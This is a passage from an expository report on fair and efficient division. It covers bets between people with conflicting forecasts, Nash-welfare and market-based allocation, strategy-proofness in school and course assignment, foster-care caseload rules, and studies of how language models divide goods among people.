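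Kurata and Nakamura conclude that society should follow this kind of shared reluctance only when people's tastes don't conflict over the outcomes involved. They show that, under this rule, society must keep at least one weighted average of every combination of forecasts that the individuals find plausible, so it can't just drop an inconvenient forecast.

### Trades and bets

Requiring people to agree on all the relevant odds would also rule out some sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is 30%. If he puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit, his expected gain is still $0.8 million. Both would also want the deal if he shared her forecast.

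Their test is designed to allow this deal and exclude pure bets. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single forecast under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to believe that forecast. The cake bet fails because Ana gains only if the chance of rain is above 50% and Ben gains only if it is below 50%.

A change fails the test's second requirement exactly when there are weights for the people affected under which the weighted sum of their utilities doesn't rise in any possible state of the world. The cake bet fails because, with equal weights, the total stays at one cake whether or not it rains.

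The case for treating bets differently from trades is that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other has the reverse preference. They swap, and both are better off. Now suppose one person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year, the other thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar on it. The mathematics is identical, but both people can enjoy their fruit after the swap, whereas one of the bettors will lose a dollar.

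Mongin also regards unanimity as spurious in a case where everyone has the same beliefs. Everyone knows the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. "Cynics" want only the first effect, "sentimentalists" want only the second, and each group likes its favorite effect enough to accept the other. But both groups knowingly get a result they prefer, much as Ana and Ben might accept a package of chatbot settings for different reasons. Dismissing that kind of agreement would mean dismissing most compromises. The objection is more persuasive when people agree because of contradictory forecasts, since at least one party's reason for agreeing is then false.

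The no-betting test can approve a plan based on a shared forecast that gives weight to events everyone involved considers impossible. Suppose two investors have 2 units each. A joint project would pay them 3 and 0 in one state, 0 and 3 in another, and 4 each in a third. The first investor is certain of the first state and the second investor is certain of the second, so both rule out the third. The project still passes, because both would gain on average if all three states were equally likely.

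Gilboa and his coauthors defend this result by arguing that if some people are wrong, all of them may be. But they admit that adding a state in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss would let a pure bet pass the test. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which each person must prefer the change under everyone's beliefs, not only their own.

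| Change | Everyone prefers it | Passes the no-betting test | Passes on each person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake bet instead of equal split | yes | no | no |
| Duel instead of no duel | yes | no | no |
| Start-up deal | yes | yes | yes |
| Two investors' project | yes | yes | no |

The looser, no-betting test is easier to apply because a planner needs only people's utilities and evidence that they want the change, while the stricter test requires the planner to know what they believe. Its designers suggest that financial regulators could ask the parties to a large deal to produce one forecast under which they all gain. The developers of a machine with several owners could ask the same of its owners for any policy that shifts power between them. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't have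 exact probabilities.

A change that fails the test isn't necessarily bad either. But unanimous support isn't enough to count it as an improvement, so the planner needs another way to choose.

### When people know different things

Even complete agreement about the odds can mislead a planner. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Let's say 1% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A planner then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Both say 1%.

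Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 99%, so both people must have drawn white. The total is therefore two, and the event they both consider very unlikely has certainly happened. A planner who averaged their forecasts would get 1% and bet the wrong way. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem, known as "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the restricted principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler.

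The remedy is to let the two people hear each other's answers, so that both will work out what happened and change their minds. Critch's result assumes that this has already happened, and that the owners know each other's current beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. Without that assumption, the machine might settle a bet that one owner would have refused after hearing what the other knew. Critch lists the exchange of information as an unsolved part of the problem, since Ana might want extra weight in return for telling Ben what she has seen.

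The same point applies to a machine that can forecast rain better than either owner. Critch's formula doesn't use the machine's forecast. The machine should at least show both owners the forecast before they agree to the bet, because they may no longer want to bet once they see it.

### Consent and stable cooperation

Suppose that Ana and Ben have talked, still disagree and still want the bet. The simplest argument for letting the machine carry it out is that the cake is theirs and they have agreed. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement to duel as proof that the duel is good, not that the gentlemen should be stopped. One can therefore accept their argument about spurious unanimity and still think that adults should be allowed to bet.

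Mongin distinguishes between preferring something and deciding on it. In his view, the principle that a people's unanimous decisions should take effect is about political legitimacy, and it can hold even when the voters had conflicting reasons. That principle supports a bet that Ana and Ben have actually negotiated, but not a system that estimates the beliefs of thousands of users and places bets between them because it predicts that they would all approve. Those users share a preference, but they haven't agreed to anything. The consent of two governments also can't settle what happens to citizens who would lose if their government's forecast turned out to be wrong.

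Critch mainly argues that leaving out a bet both sides want makes a policy less attractive to both, and so makes a deal less likely. Without a deal to share a machine, the owners may build separate ones that compete, and for countries this could mean an arms race with less time to check that the systems are safe. If that outcome is bad enough, avoiding it is a strong reason to allow the bet, even for someone who thinks the forecasts behind it are foolish.

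But the bet that makes a deal attractive at the start can make it unattractive later. The frozen-lake experiment gives a small illustration.

Desai and colleagues repeatedly estimated the losing owner's expected reward for the rest of the run, using 100 simulations based on that owner's beliefs. In the world without slipping, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the machine turned toward goal 1, and then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first owner could see after one move that the machine would never reach goal 1. An owner who expects to lose has a strong reason to switch the machine off if they can. The arrangement is stable only if the loser can't leave or would do even worse by leaving.

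Critch's formula doesn't guarantee the second of these, and Critch notes that negotiators would have to account for each side's fallback separately. They would also need to stop owners from misreporting their beliefs.

The owners could limit the stakes instead. Suppose the machine gives three quarters of the cake to whoever is right about the rain and one quarter to the other. Ana and Ben each expect 0.7 of the cake, which is less than the 0.9 they expect from the full bet but more than the 0.5 from an equal split. This plan is Pareto-inferior ex ante, and it still fails the no-betting test. But the loser gets some cake, so they have less reason to break the agreement.

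## How can a system find an efficient division, and what must it give up?

In January 2016, one of four brothers who had inherited more than 30 pieces of furniture wrote to Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that helps people divide things fairly. Four people can divide 30 goods in about 10¹⁸ ways, far too many to compare one by one.

Finding an efficient division is easy when values are *additive*, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The system can assign each person a positive weight and give each good to the person whose value for it, multiplied by their weight, is highest. This maximizes the weighted sum of utilities, so the result is efficient, but it may give one person nearly everything. Finding a division that is both efficient and fair is harder, and it is harder still to do so without rewarding people who lie about what they want.

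### Maximizing the product of utilities

The brother had tried Spliddit's demo with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone. He asked why the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Every way of handing out all five goods is efficient here, because nobody can gain unless someone else gives up a good. The site's program first found the strongest fairness guarantee it could meet, which was one good each, and then maximized total points. The total is 1,000 however the program hands out the other two goods, so maximizing it did not favor 2–2–1 over 3–1–1.

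*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) recommends choosing the division with the largest *Nash product*, the product of everyone's utilities. If we count utility in goods, this rule favors 2–2–1, with a product of 4, over 3–1–1, with a product of 3. Spliddit has used this rule since May 2016.

A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. This is often impossible when goods can't be split, as when two people want the only good available. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), allows one person to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy.

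The division with the largest product, (80, 40), gives Ana the laptop and the camera and Ben the bicycle. Ben envies Ana, because he values her share at 60 and his own at 40. None of the eight divisions is envy-free, because each person values all three goods together at 100 and so would need a share they value at 50 or more. But this division is EF1, because without the laptop, Ana's share would be worth only 25 to Ben, less than his bicycle.

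Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with additive values, a division with the largest Nash product is always efficient and EF1. Efficiency is simple to prove, since a Pareto improvement would raise at least one number in the product and lower none.

For the second half, suppose Ben would still envy Ana whichever good we removed from her share. Each of her goods makes up some fraction of the share's value to her and some fraction of its value to Ben. Both sets of fractions add up to 1, so at least one good that Ben wants makes up no larger a fraction for Ana than for him. Say it makes up a fifth of the share's value to Ben. Moving it to him then reduces Ana's utility by at most 20%. The good is worth a quarter as much to Ben as the rest of her share, and he values the rest more than everything he has, so his utility rises by more than 25%. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the product of their utilities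 goes up, so the original division did not have the largest product. The numbers cancel in the same way for any other fraction.

The proof assumes that everyone can get something they value. When that is impossible, the system finds the largest group of people who can all get something they value, and maximizes the product among them.

EF1 alone is easy to achieve. People can take turns picking their favorite remaining good, as in a sports draft. But the result may be inefficient. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing four other goods:

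| | Piano | Desk | Rug | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 30 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Ben's value | 70 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

If Ana picks first, she takes the piano, Ben takes the desk, Ana takes the rug and Ben gets the lamp. The payoffs are (52, 22). If Ana then swapped the piano for the desk and the lamp, the payoffs would be (70, 70). This division also has the largest product of payoffs. The draft can't produce it because it gives each person two goods.

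Adding a fairness requirement to another objective can also lead to a Pareto-inferior division. Caragiannis and colleagues found cases where the EF1 division with the highest total utility is Pareto-inferior, because every division that dominates it violates EF1. The same can happen with maximin. *Welfarist* rules rank divisions using only people's utilities, and the Nash product is the only one that guarantees EF1. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that it remains the only one even if the requirement is relaxed to allow envy that can be eliminated by removing any fixed number of goods, rather than just one.

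A fairness standard stricter than EF1 can rule out efficiency. One such standard, EFX, requires envy to disappear whichever good we remove from the envied share, even the least valuable one. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives an example with four people and eight goods in which every division that meets EFX is Pareto-inferior.

The guarantee also depends on additive values, which are often unrealistic because a second laptop is usually worth less than the first. Caragiannis and colleagues couldn't determine whether an efficient EF1 division always exists when each extra good adds less value the more a person already has. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, gave an example with two people and six goods where no such division exists. They also proved that for two people with values of this kind, there is always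 an efficient division in which each person values their own share at least two thirds as much as the other's share with one good removed.

### Searching and checking

No known method finds the largest Nash product quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because the problem is NP-hard. In practice, the problem is often manageable. On Spliddit, each person spreads 1,000 points over the goods, and Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program for values of this kind that handles 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. Other methods they tried couldn't handle 5 people and 15 goods in a minute. Some fast methods find a division whose geometric mean of utilities (the nth root of the product, for n people) is within a fixed factor of the largest possible, but that division may not be efficient or EF1.

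Checking whether a given division is efficient can be harder than finding an efficient one. Suppose Ana has a painting worth 1,000 points to her and 1,000.5 to Ben. Ben has 50 smaller goods, each worth a whole number of points to him, and Ana values each one the same as he does. Moving only small goods shifts points from one person to the other, so any Pareto improvement must give Ben the painting. Ana needs at least 1,000 points of small goods in return, and Ben will give up at most 1,000.5. The division is inefficient exactly when some of the small goods add up to 1,000, and there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to consider.

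*Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) uses trades of this kind in its proofs. Checking efficiency is *coNP-hard* even for two people with additive values, so again there is no known method that is always fast. An auditor who has only the final division may be unable to tell whether it is efficient. If the system also publishes positive weights, the auditor can easily confirm that the division is efficient by checking that every good went to the person with the highest weighted value. Some efficient divisions, such as (45, 65), can't pass this check because they don't maximize any weighted sum.

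### Buying with equal budgets

Another method uses an imaginary market. Everyone gets the same amount of play money, and the system looks for prices at which every good is sold and each person gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Economists call the result a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. It is envy-free because everyone could have bought anyone else's bundle. It is also efficient for people who, like Ana and Ben, always want more. Any bundle Ana would prefer costs more than she has, and any bundle she likes equally costs at least all she has. The same is true for everyone else, so a Pareto improvement would cost more in total than all the money in the market.

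Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100 and can share goods by time. The prices are about $68 for the laptop, $53 for the camera and $78 for the bicycle. Ana buys the camera and 68% of the laptop's time, and Ben buys the bicycle and the rest of the laptop's time. Their payoffs are about (66, 51), the same as in Nash's bargaining solution when both get nothing if they fail to agree. The two match because, with additive values and divisible goods, the equal-budget market always selects a division with the largest Nash product.

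The method can fail when goods are indivisible. If two students with $100 each want the last seat in a course, both will buy it at any price up to $100, and neither can afford it at a higher price. But if one student has $101, only that student can afford the seat at $100.50. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proved that with slightly unequal budgets, there are always prices at which the courses come close to filling exactly. He measured the mismatch as the square root of the sum of the squared surpluses and shortages. If there are 25 courses and each student takes at most five, the mismatch is at most about eight seats, however many students there are. A student may still envy another's schedule, but removing some single course from that schedule would end the envy.

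Business schools including Wharton and Columbia assign courses this way, using a system called Course Match. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) explains that each student rates courses from 0 to 100 and can add a bonus or penalty for taking two particular courses together. The program searches for suitable prices, then raises the price of any course that is still overfull. Finally, it gives everyone a little more money and lets students buy leftover seats one at a time. Finding the prices for a large school used to take about a day on a big computing cluster, but a newer method takes less than ten minutes on a laptop.

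The prices have to be free to vary. An organization could share its AI training hardware by giving each team a quota of chip-hours and deducting the same amount for an hour at busy and quiet times. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) proves that any such rule is sometimes inefficient. In one of its examples, a team saves its quota for a more valuable round, and chips that it could have used sit idle.

### Rewarding honest answers

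Both methods require information about what people want, and both can reward lying. Suppose a system maximizes the Nash product. If Ben says he values the laptop at 50, the bicycle at 35 and the camera at 15, the system will give him the laptop and the bicycle, which are really worth 75 to him. Honest answers would have got him only the bicycle, worth 40.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. For assigning bundles such as course schedules, Szilvia Pápai and John Hatfield proved that the only efficient strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. Under such a rule, the first student takes any schedule they like and the others choose in turn from what is left, so the last student may find every popular course full.

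The first of two ways around this result is to restrict how people can value goods. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that if everyone values each good at either 1 or 0, maximizing the Nash product with a suitable tie-break gives a division that is efficient and EF1, and the members of a group who lie together can't all gain. This may suit shifts that people either can or can't work, but not a laptop and a bicycle, since someone may want both but prefer one.

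The other way is to accept small incentives to lie. In Course Match, a single student in a large school has hardly any effect on prices, so lying rarely helps. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) describes a rule that is exactly efficient for the preferences people report and treats people who report the same preferences equally. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the group grows, provided the mix of reports is close to a baseline mix. The same bound applies to envy.

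### One item each

The conflict remains when each person gets only one item. Suppose four people need one room each. Ana and Ben rank the rooms a, b, c, d from best to worst, while Cleo and Dan rank them b, a, d, c.

A common method is *random priority*, which draws a random order and lets each person in turn take their favorite remaining room. It is strategy-proof because no one can do better than take the best room left. If Ana comes first, she gets a. If she comes second, she gets b when Ben is ahead of her and a otherwise. If she comes third, a and b are already taken, so she gets c. If she comes last, she gets d when Ben is third and c otherwise. Overall, her chances are 5/12 for a, 1/12 for b, 5/12 for c and 1/12 for d.

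Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed the *probabilistic serial* rule as an alternative. It treats each room as a cake made of probability. Everyone starts eating their favorite room at the same speed and moves on to their next choice when it runs out. Ana and Ben finish room a at the halfway point, just as Cleo and Dan finish room b. Ana and Ben then share room c while Cleo and Dan share room d. The system then holds a lottery in which each person's chance of getting a room equals the share of it they ate.

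| Chance of getting one's | Random priority | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| first choice | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| second choice | 1/12 | 0 |
| third choice | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| fourth choice | 1/12 | 0 |

These chances apply to all four people, each according to their own ranking. The serial rule is better for everyone because it turns a 1/12 chance of their second choice into an extra 1/12 chance of their first, and a 1/12 chance of their fourth choice into an extra 1/12 chance of their third. We can tell this without knowing how much anyone prefers one room to another.

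Every result of random priority is efficient ex post. If Ana and then Ben choose first, Ben gets b, and if Cleo and then Dan choose first, Dan gets a. Either way, no one can gain without someone else losing. But random priority is inefficient ex ante here, because before the order is drawn, Ben would give Dan his chance of b in exchange for an equal chance of a, and Dan would accept.

The serial rule, however, isn't strategy-proof. Suppose there are three rooms. Ana and Ben rank them a, b, c, while Cleo ranks them b, c, a. Ana values a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0. If she is honest, she gets half of a and then a sixth of b, for an expected value of 6.5. If she claims to like b best, she gets half of b and then a quarter of a, for an expected value of 7.

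*On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) explains that Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved a limit on all such rules. When there are at least four people, no rule can simultaneously be strategy-proof, give the same chances to people with the same ranking, and always avoid lotteries that are worse for everyone in the way random priority was here. Random priority gives up efficiency, and the serial rule gives up strategy-proofness. Letting people choose in a fixed order is efficient and strategy-proof but gives up equal treatment, since whoever is first always gets their favorite room.

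### School places in New York

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, measured what strategy-proofness costs in a real system. They had helped New York City redesign the way it assigns more than 90,000 students a year to public high schools. The city now uses *deferred acceptance*, which works in rounds:

1. Each student applies to their favorite school.
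2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to their next choice, and the school compares the new applicants with those it is holding.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

The procedure is strategy-proof for students. It is also *stable*, which means no student would rather attend a school that has a free place for them or has admitted someone it ranks below them. Many schools rank large groups of students equally, so the city breaks ties by giving each student a lottery number.

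The lottery can cause inefficiency. Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana prefers South, then North, then East. Ben and Cleo both prefer North, then South, then East. South ranks Ben first, Ana second and Cleo third. North has no preference, but the lottery puts Ana first, Cleo second and Ben third.

Ana applies to South, while Ben and Cleo apply to North, which rejects Ben. Ben then applies to South and displaces Ana, who applies to North and displaces Cleo. Cleo applies to South, is rejected, and ends up at East. Ana is now at North and Ben at South, although each would prefer the other's place. Swapping them would hurt no student, and North has no preference between them.

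Adding a final step that carries out such swaps can give students a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose Ana really preferred East to North. If she said so, she would apply to East after losing her place at South, and stay there. Cleo would keep North, Ben would have South, and no swap could help anyone without hurting someone else. But if Ana pretended to prefer North to East, she could trigger the swap and get into South, her favorite. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof rule gives every student a result at least as good as deferred acceptance does and some students a better one.

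They then estimated the losses using the rankings that about 79,000 eighth graders submitted for 2006–07, averaging over 250 simulated lotteries. In every lottery, some students could have moved to a school they preferred without hurting any other student or making the result unstable. On average, there were about 1,500 such students (1.9%). If the city also gave up stability, another 4,300 (5.5%) could have moved up. In Boston, the losses were negligible.

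These figures assume that students would submit the same rankings under a rule that rewards lying, so the real gains could be smaller. Giving up stability would also create new complaints from almost 35,000 students, who would each prefer a school that had admitted someone it ranked below them. Over 90% of these cases involved programs that rank their own applicants, and these programs might start making private arrangements with students they preferred. Some schools had hidden places from the city for this purpose under the old system.

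If the city gives up stability, it can get both strategy-proofness and efficiency by letting students choose schools in a fixed order. But some students would then do worse than under deferred acceptance, so this wouldn't be a Pareto improvement on the current system.

### Equal caseloads

Rules can also be inefficient because they share out work equally. Many US foster care agencies use rotation, which gives each new case to the caseworker who has waited longest. Rotation is simple and keeps caseloads equal, but it ignores what caseworkers want. They may care about a child's age, language or location, sometimes for serious reasons. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) quotes a caseworker who once had a baby die on her caseload and whose manager now checks with her before assigning a case with a baby.

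Highsmith proves that the probability of rotation being inefficient approaches 100% over time. Every caseworker eventually gets every type of case, so any two caseworkers whose relative preferences differ could both have gained by trading cases.

The proposed replacement is another market with play money. Caseworkers report their preferences, and a program uses these to buy each of them chances of receiving each type of future case. The program cuts the budget of anyone who would end up with too many cases and raises the budget of anyone who would end up with too few. When a case arrives, a lottery assigns it according to these chances. The result is efficient both ex ante and ex post, and everyone has the same expected caseload.

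Actual caseloads will differ in the short run. A typical caseworker handles about 14 cases a quarter, and Highsmith calculates that the average gap between a caseworker's actual caseload and an equal share is at most about 3.7 cases. Some gap is unavoidable, because no rule can always be efficient ex post and also keep everyone within one case of an equal share.

A rule also cannot be efficient ex post, balanced in the long run and strategy-proof all at once. Any two are possible. For example, giving all the cases to one person is efficient and strategy-proof in a model where everyone always wants more cases. Under Highsmith's rule, caseworkers can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In large agencies with varied cases, the chance of a substantial gain becomes very small if the agency balances the number of cases. If it balances their difficulty instead, the gains can remain large.

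An efficient division for the caseworkers could still be bad for the children, whose preferences don't enter the calculation. In most of Highsmith's simulations, the new rule raised the rate of successful outcomes by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with rotation. This gain assumed that caseworkers tend to prefer cases they handle well. If they instead preferred cases they handled badly, perhaps because those took less effort, the effect reversed. Highsmith's test for predicting which way the effect will go needs only past results and a survey of preferences. With about 20 caseworkers and six types of case, it was right about 90% of the time in simulations. No agency has yet tried the rule.

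### When the system predicts what people want

All these guarantees apply to the preferences that the system works with. If it predicts them, it may be wrong.

Suppose a system confuses the bicycle with the camera when it estimates Ana's and Ben's values. It estimates that Ana values the laptop at 45, the bicycle at 35 and the camera at 20, and that Ben values them at 35, 25 and 40. Giving Ana the laptop and bicycle and Ben the camera appears to maximize the Nash product, with payoffs of (80, 40). The real payoffs are (65, 25), and both would gain 15 points if Ana traded the bicycle for Ben's camera.

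Although the system solved its problem perfectly, the division isn't EF1 either. Ben has a camera worth 25 to him, and if we removed one good from Ana's share, he would still envy her the laptop, worth 35 to him, or the bicycle, worth 40.

Small prediction errors do limited damage. Suppose a division is efficient according to the predictions, and every prediction of what a share is worth to someone is within 5 points of the true value. Under any other division, at least one person isn't predicted to gain. That person's real gain is at most 10 points, so no alternative can make everyone more than 10 points better off. This guarantee holds for any efficient rule, but it is weak when the errors are large.

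People also make mistakes when they report their own preferences. Budish and Judd Kessler tested Course Match in a laboratory. On average, students rated only half of the 25 courses, and most reported no bonuses or penalties for pairs of courses. When choosing between two schedules, students contradicted their own ratings about 16% of the time.

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes with machine learning. Their system trains a small neural network on each student's ratings and uses it to find promising schedules within the student's budget. It asks the student to choose between two schedules, retrains the network on the answer and picks the next question. After the last question, it runs Course Match on the network's predictions.

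In one example, a student's true values for four courses are 85, 70, 50 and 40, but she reports them as 75, 77, 42 and 45. She can afford any two courses except the first two together. Course Match would give her the second and fourth, worth 110 to her. After asking her two questions, the new system finds the first and third, worth 135.

They tested the system on 100 simulated students, who each chose up to five of 25 courses and made mistakes modeled on those in the laboratory. The results below are percentages of the average utility that Course Match would achieve if it knew everyone's true preferences.

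| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Students choose in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| With 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| With 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| With 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match, no mistakes in ratings | 98.8 | 72.7 |

The last row shows that students' mistakes cause a much larger loss than the limits of the rating form. Ten well-chosen questions recover less than half of the loss for the average student. The change also isn't a Pareto improvement. When only one student used the new feature and answered ten questions, that student preferred the new schedule in 78.5% of cases but the old one in 10.4%. The simulated students always answered the questions correctly, although the authors report that the gains stay high even with many wrong answers.

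In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each student describes what they want in a paragraph, and a language model answers the comparison questions for them. Every model tested answered correctly more than 71% of the time, and the training method tolerates errors as long as more than half the answers are right. In a simulation, this approach raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with using the initial ratings alone, and 74% of students preferred their new schedule. Having students answer 20 questions themselves raised the value by 14.2%.

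But the students were simulated, and another language model had written their descriptions from their exact numerical preferences. Real students may leave out more, or not know what they want. The experiment also gave every course unlimited places, so one student's choice never affected another's. It therefore tested how well the system learns what each student wants, but not how well it divides scarce places among students who want the same courses.

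## Do language models choose efficient divisions when asked to share things out?

People who want to divide a few goods may ask a chatbot for a fair division instead of looking for a special program. Nobody has programmed a language model to maximize the Nash product or any other measure of a good division, so researchers have to give it problems and see what it chooses.

### Ten small problems

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a questionnaire study published in 2007. Each problem involves dividing three to six goods among two or three people, and three of the problems also include some money. Hosseini and Khanna told the models what each good was worth to each person, allowed them to throw goods away, and asked for the division they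 considered fairest. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

| | Efficient | Envy-free | As equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.8% | 43.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 40.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1% | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.0% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 38.6% | 7.9% |

An answer can count in more than one column. Three of the models gave efficient answers more often than people did, but 29% to 60% of each model's answers were still Pareto-inferior.

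In two of the problems, efficiency conflicts with avoiding envy. In the first, one person values three goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the other values them at 47, 48 and 5. If each gets their favorite, the payoffs are (49, 48) and neither envies the other. But whoever also gets the third good will be envied. For example, if the second person gets it, the first values that person's share at 51 and their own at 49. In the questionnaire, 70.4% of people chose (49, 48) and threw the third good away. In a similar problem with three people and four goods, 64.4% chose an envy-free division that left the least valuable good unused.

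The models also threw these goods away, but not necessarily to prevent envy. Claude tended to give each person one item they valued highly and discard whatever was left, which happens to produce an envy-free division in both problems. (Whether preventing envy could justify the waste is a separate question.)

People and models differed most over exact equality. In another problem, three people value four goods as follows:

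| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Second person | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Third person | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

Giving good 4 to the first person, goods 1 and 2 to the second and good 3 to the third makes everyone's payoff 45. Giving good 1 to the first person, goods 2 and 3 to the second and good 4 to the third makes the payoffs (48, 60, 52), which is better for all three. Even so, 32.6% of people chose the equal division and 28.1% chose the better one. GPT-4o chose the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often chose (48, 60, 52), while Llama usually chose (48, 20, 97), which has the largest total.

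Another problem casts doubt on the apparent explanation that the models prefer efficiency to equality. It includes 5 units of money, which can make three people exactly equal without waste, so the equal division is also efficient. 55.1% of people chose that division. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then turned five problems into multiple-choice questions with four or five possible divisions each. GPT-4o now picked the exactly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. In the problem with four goods, both models picked (45, 45, 45) in over 80% of their answers, although (48, 60, 52) was also an option.

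In Ana and Ben's problem, one of the five, both models usually picked the division that gives Ana the camera, Ben the laptop and nobody the bicycle, for payoffs of (35, 35). Three of the other four options, (45, 40), (45, 65) and (80, 40), were better for both people. Gemini and Llama hardly ever picked an equal division, and Gemini most often picked the division with the largest total payoff.

GPT-4o and Claude could therefore appear to favor efficiency, or to favor equality almost regardless of how much efficiency was lost, depending on whether they had to construct a division or only choose one.

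### Mistakes and choices

A likely reason for the reversal is that equal divisions are hard to find. A model can get an efficient division, and the largest total, by giving each good to whoever values it most. To find an equal division, it has to compare whole divisions. The models' explanations often described handing out goods one by one, and they contained errors such as misjudging which of two numbers was larger.

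Even when Hosseini and Khanna told the models directly to make Ana's and Ben's payoffs equal, GPT-4o found (35, 35) in only 16% of its attempts, Claude in 12%, and Gemini and Llama in 1% each. When told to maximize the total, every model succeeded at least 88% of the time. So a model's failure to propose an equal division is weak evidence that it would reject one. An efficient answer is also weak evidence that the model was aiming for efficiency, since a simple shortcut can produce the same answer.

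But mistakes don't explain everything. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, as well as 4,835 real ones from Spliddit. They asked for a "fair" division and told the models to give only the answer, without any reasoning. They then scored how close each answer came to various standards. On average, the models scored 99–100% for efficiency but only 17–36% for EF1. Maximizing the Nash product scored 100% for both. (A score of 99% means that the answers were nearly efficient on average, not that 99% of them were exactly efficient.)

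In many of the random problems, some people's values added up to much more than others'. A model that gives each good to whoever reports the highest number favors people who use big numbers, whether or not they care more. As these differences grew, the models' divisions became less fair, while total utility stayed high. Maximizing the Nash product avoids this bias because rescaling one person's values doesn't change which division has the highest product.

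Cookson and colleagues next asked for an EF1 division explicitly and defined the term. This made the answers somewhat fairer, but fairness still fell as the differences grew. They then presented the same task as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. Fairness no longer fell for GPT-4o and Gemini, but it still did for Claude. The calculation was the same, so a lack of skill can't fully explain those two models' earlier results. Describing the task as a division problem seems to have pushed their answers toward a large total.

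Other changes in wording had effects that no theory of fairness could justify. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the answer in a fixed computer-readable format from the start, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With this format, Gemini gave the same division 99 times out of 100 in one problem, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order. But Cookson and colleagues found that describing the goods as objects, family heirlooms or company machines made little difference.

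Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict what a chatbot would do today. The arithmetic errors are also avoidable, because a system that can run code can check all 256 ways of giving four goods to three people or throwing them away. Cookson and colleagues suggest using a language model to interpret what people want, for example by noticing that two goods are substitutes. A conventional algorithm would then divide the goods, though someone would still have to choose what it maximizes.

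### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, and asked them to judge their own share instead of dividing goods for others. In each question, the model was one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. The researchers already had answers from 150 people, so they ran each model 150 times and gave each run the ten questions that one of those people had answered.

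In one version, participants saw how much every pirate valued their own share and the participant's share. Participants could keep their share or swap it with one of the pirates. The table shows how often they made each kind of swap when it was available.

| | Neither pirate loses | Only the participant gains | Only the other pirate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.5% | 71.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
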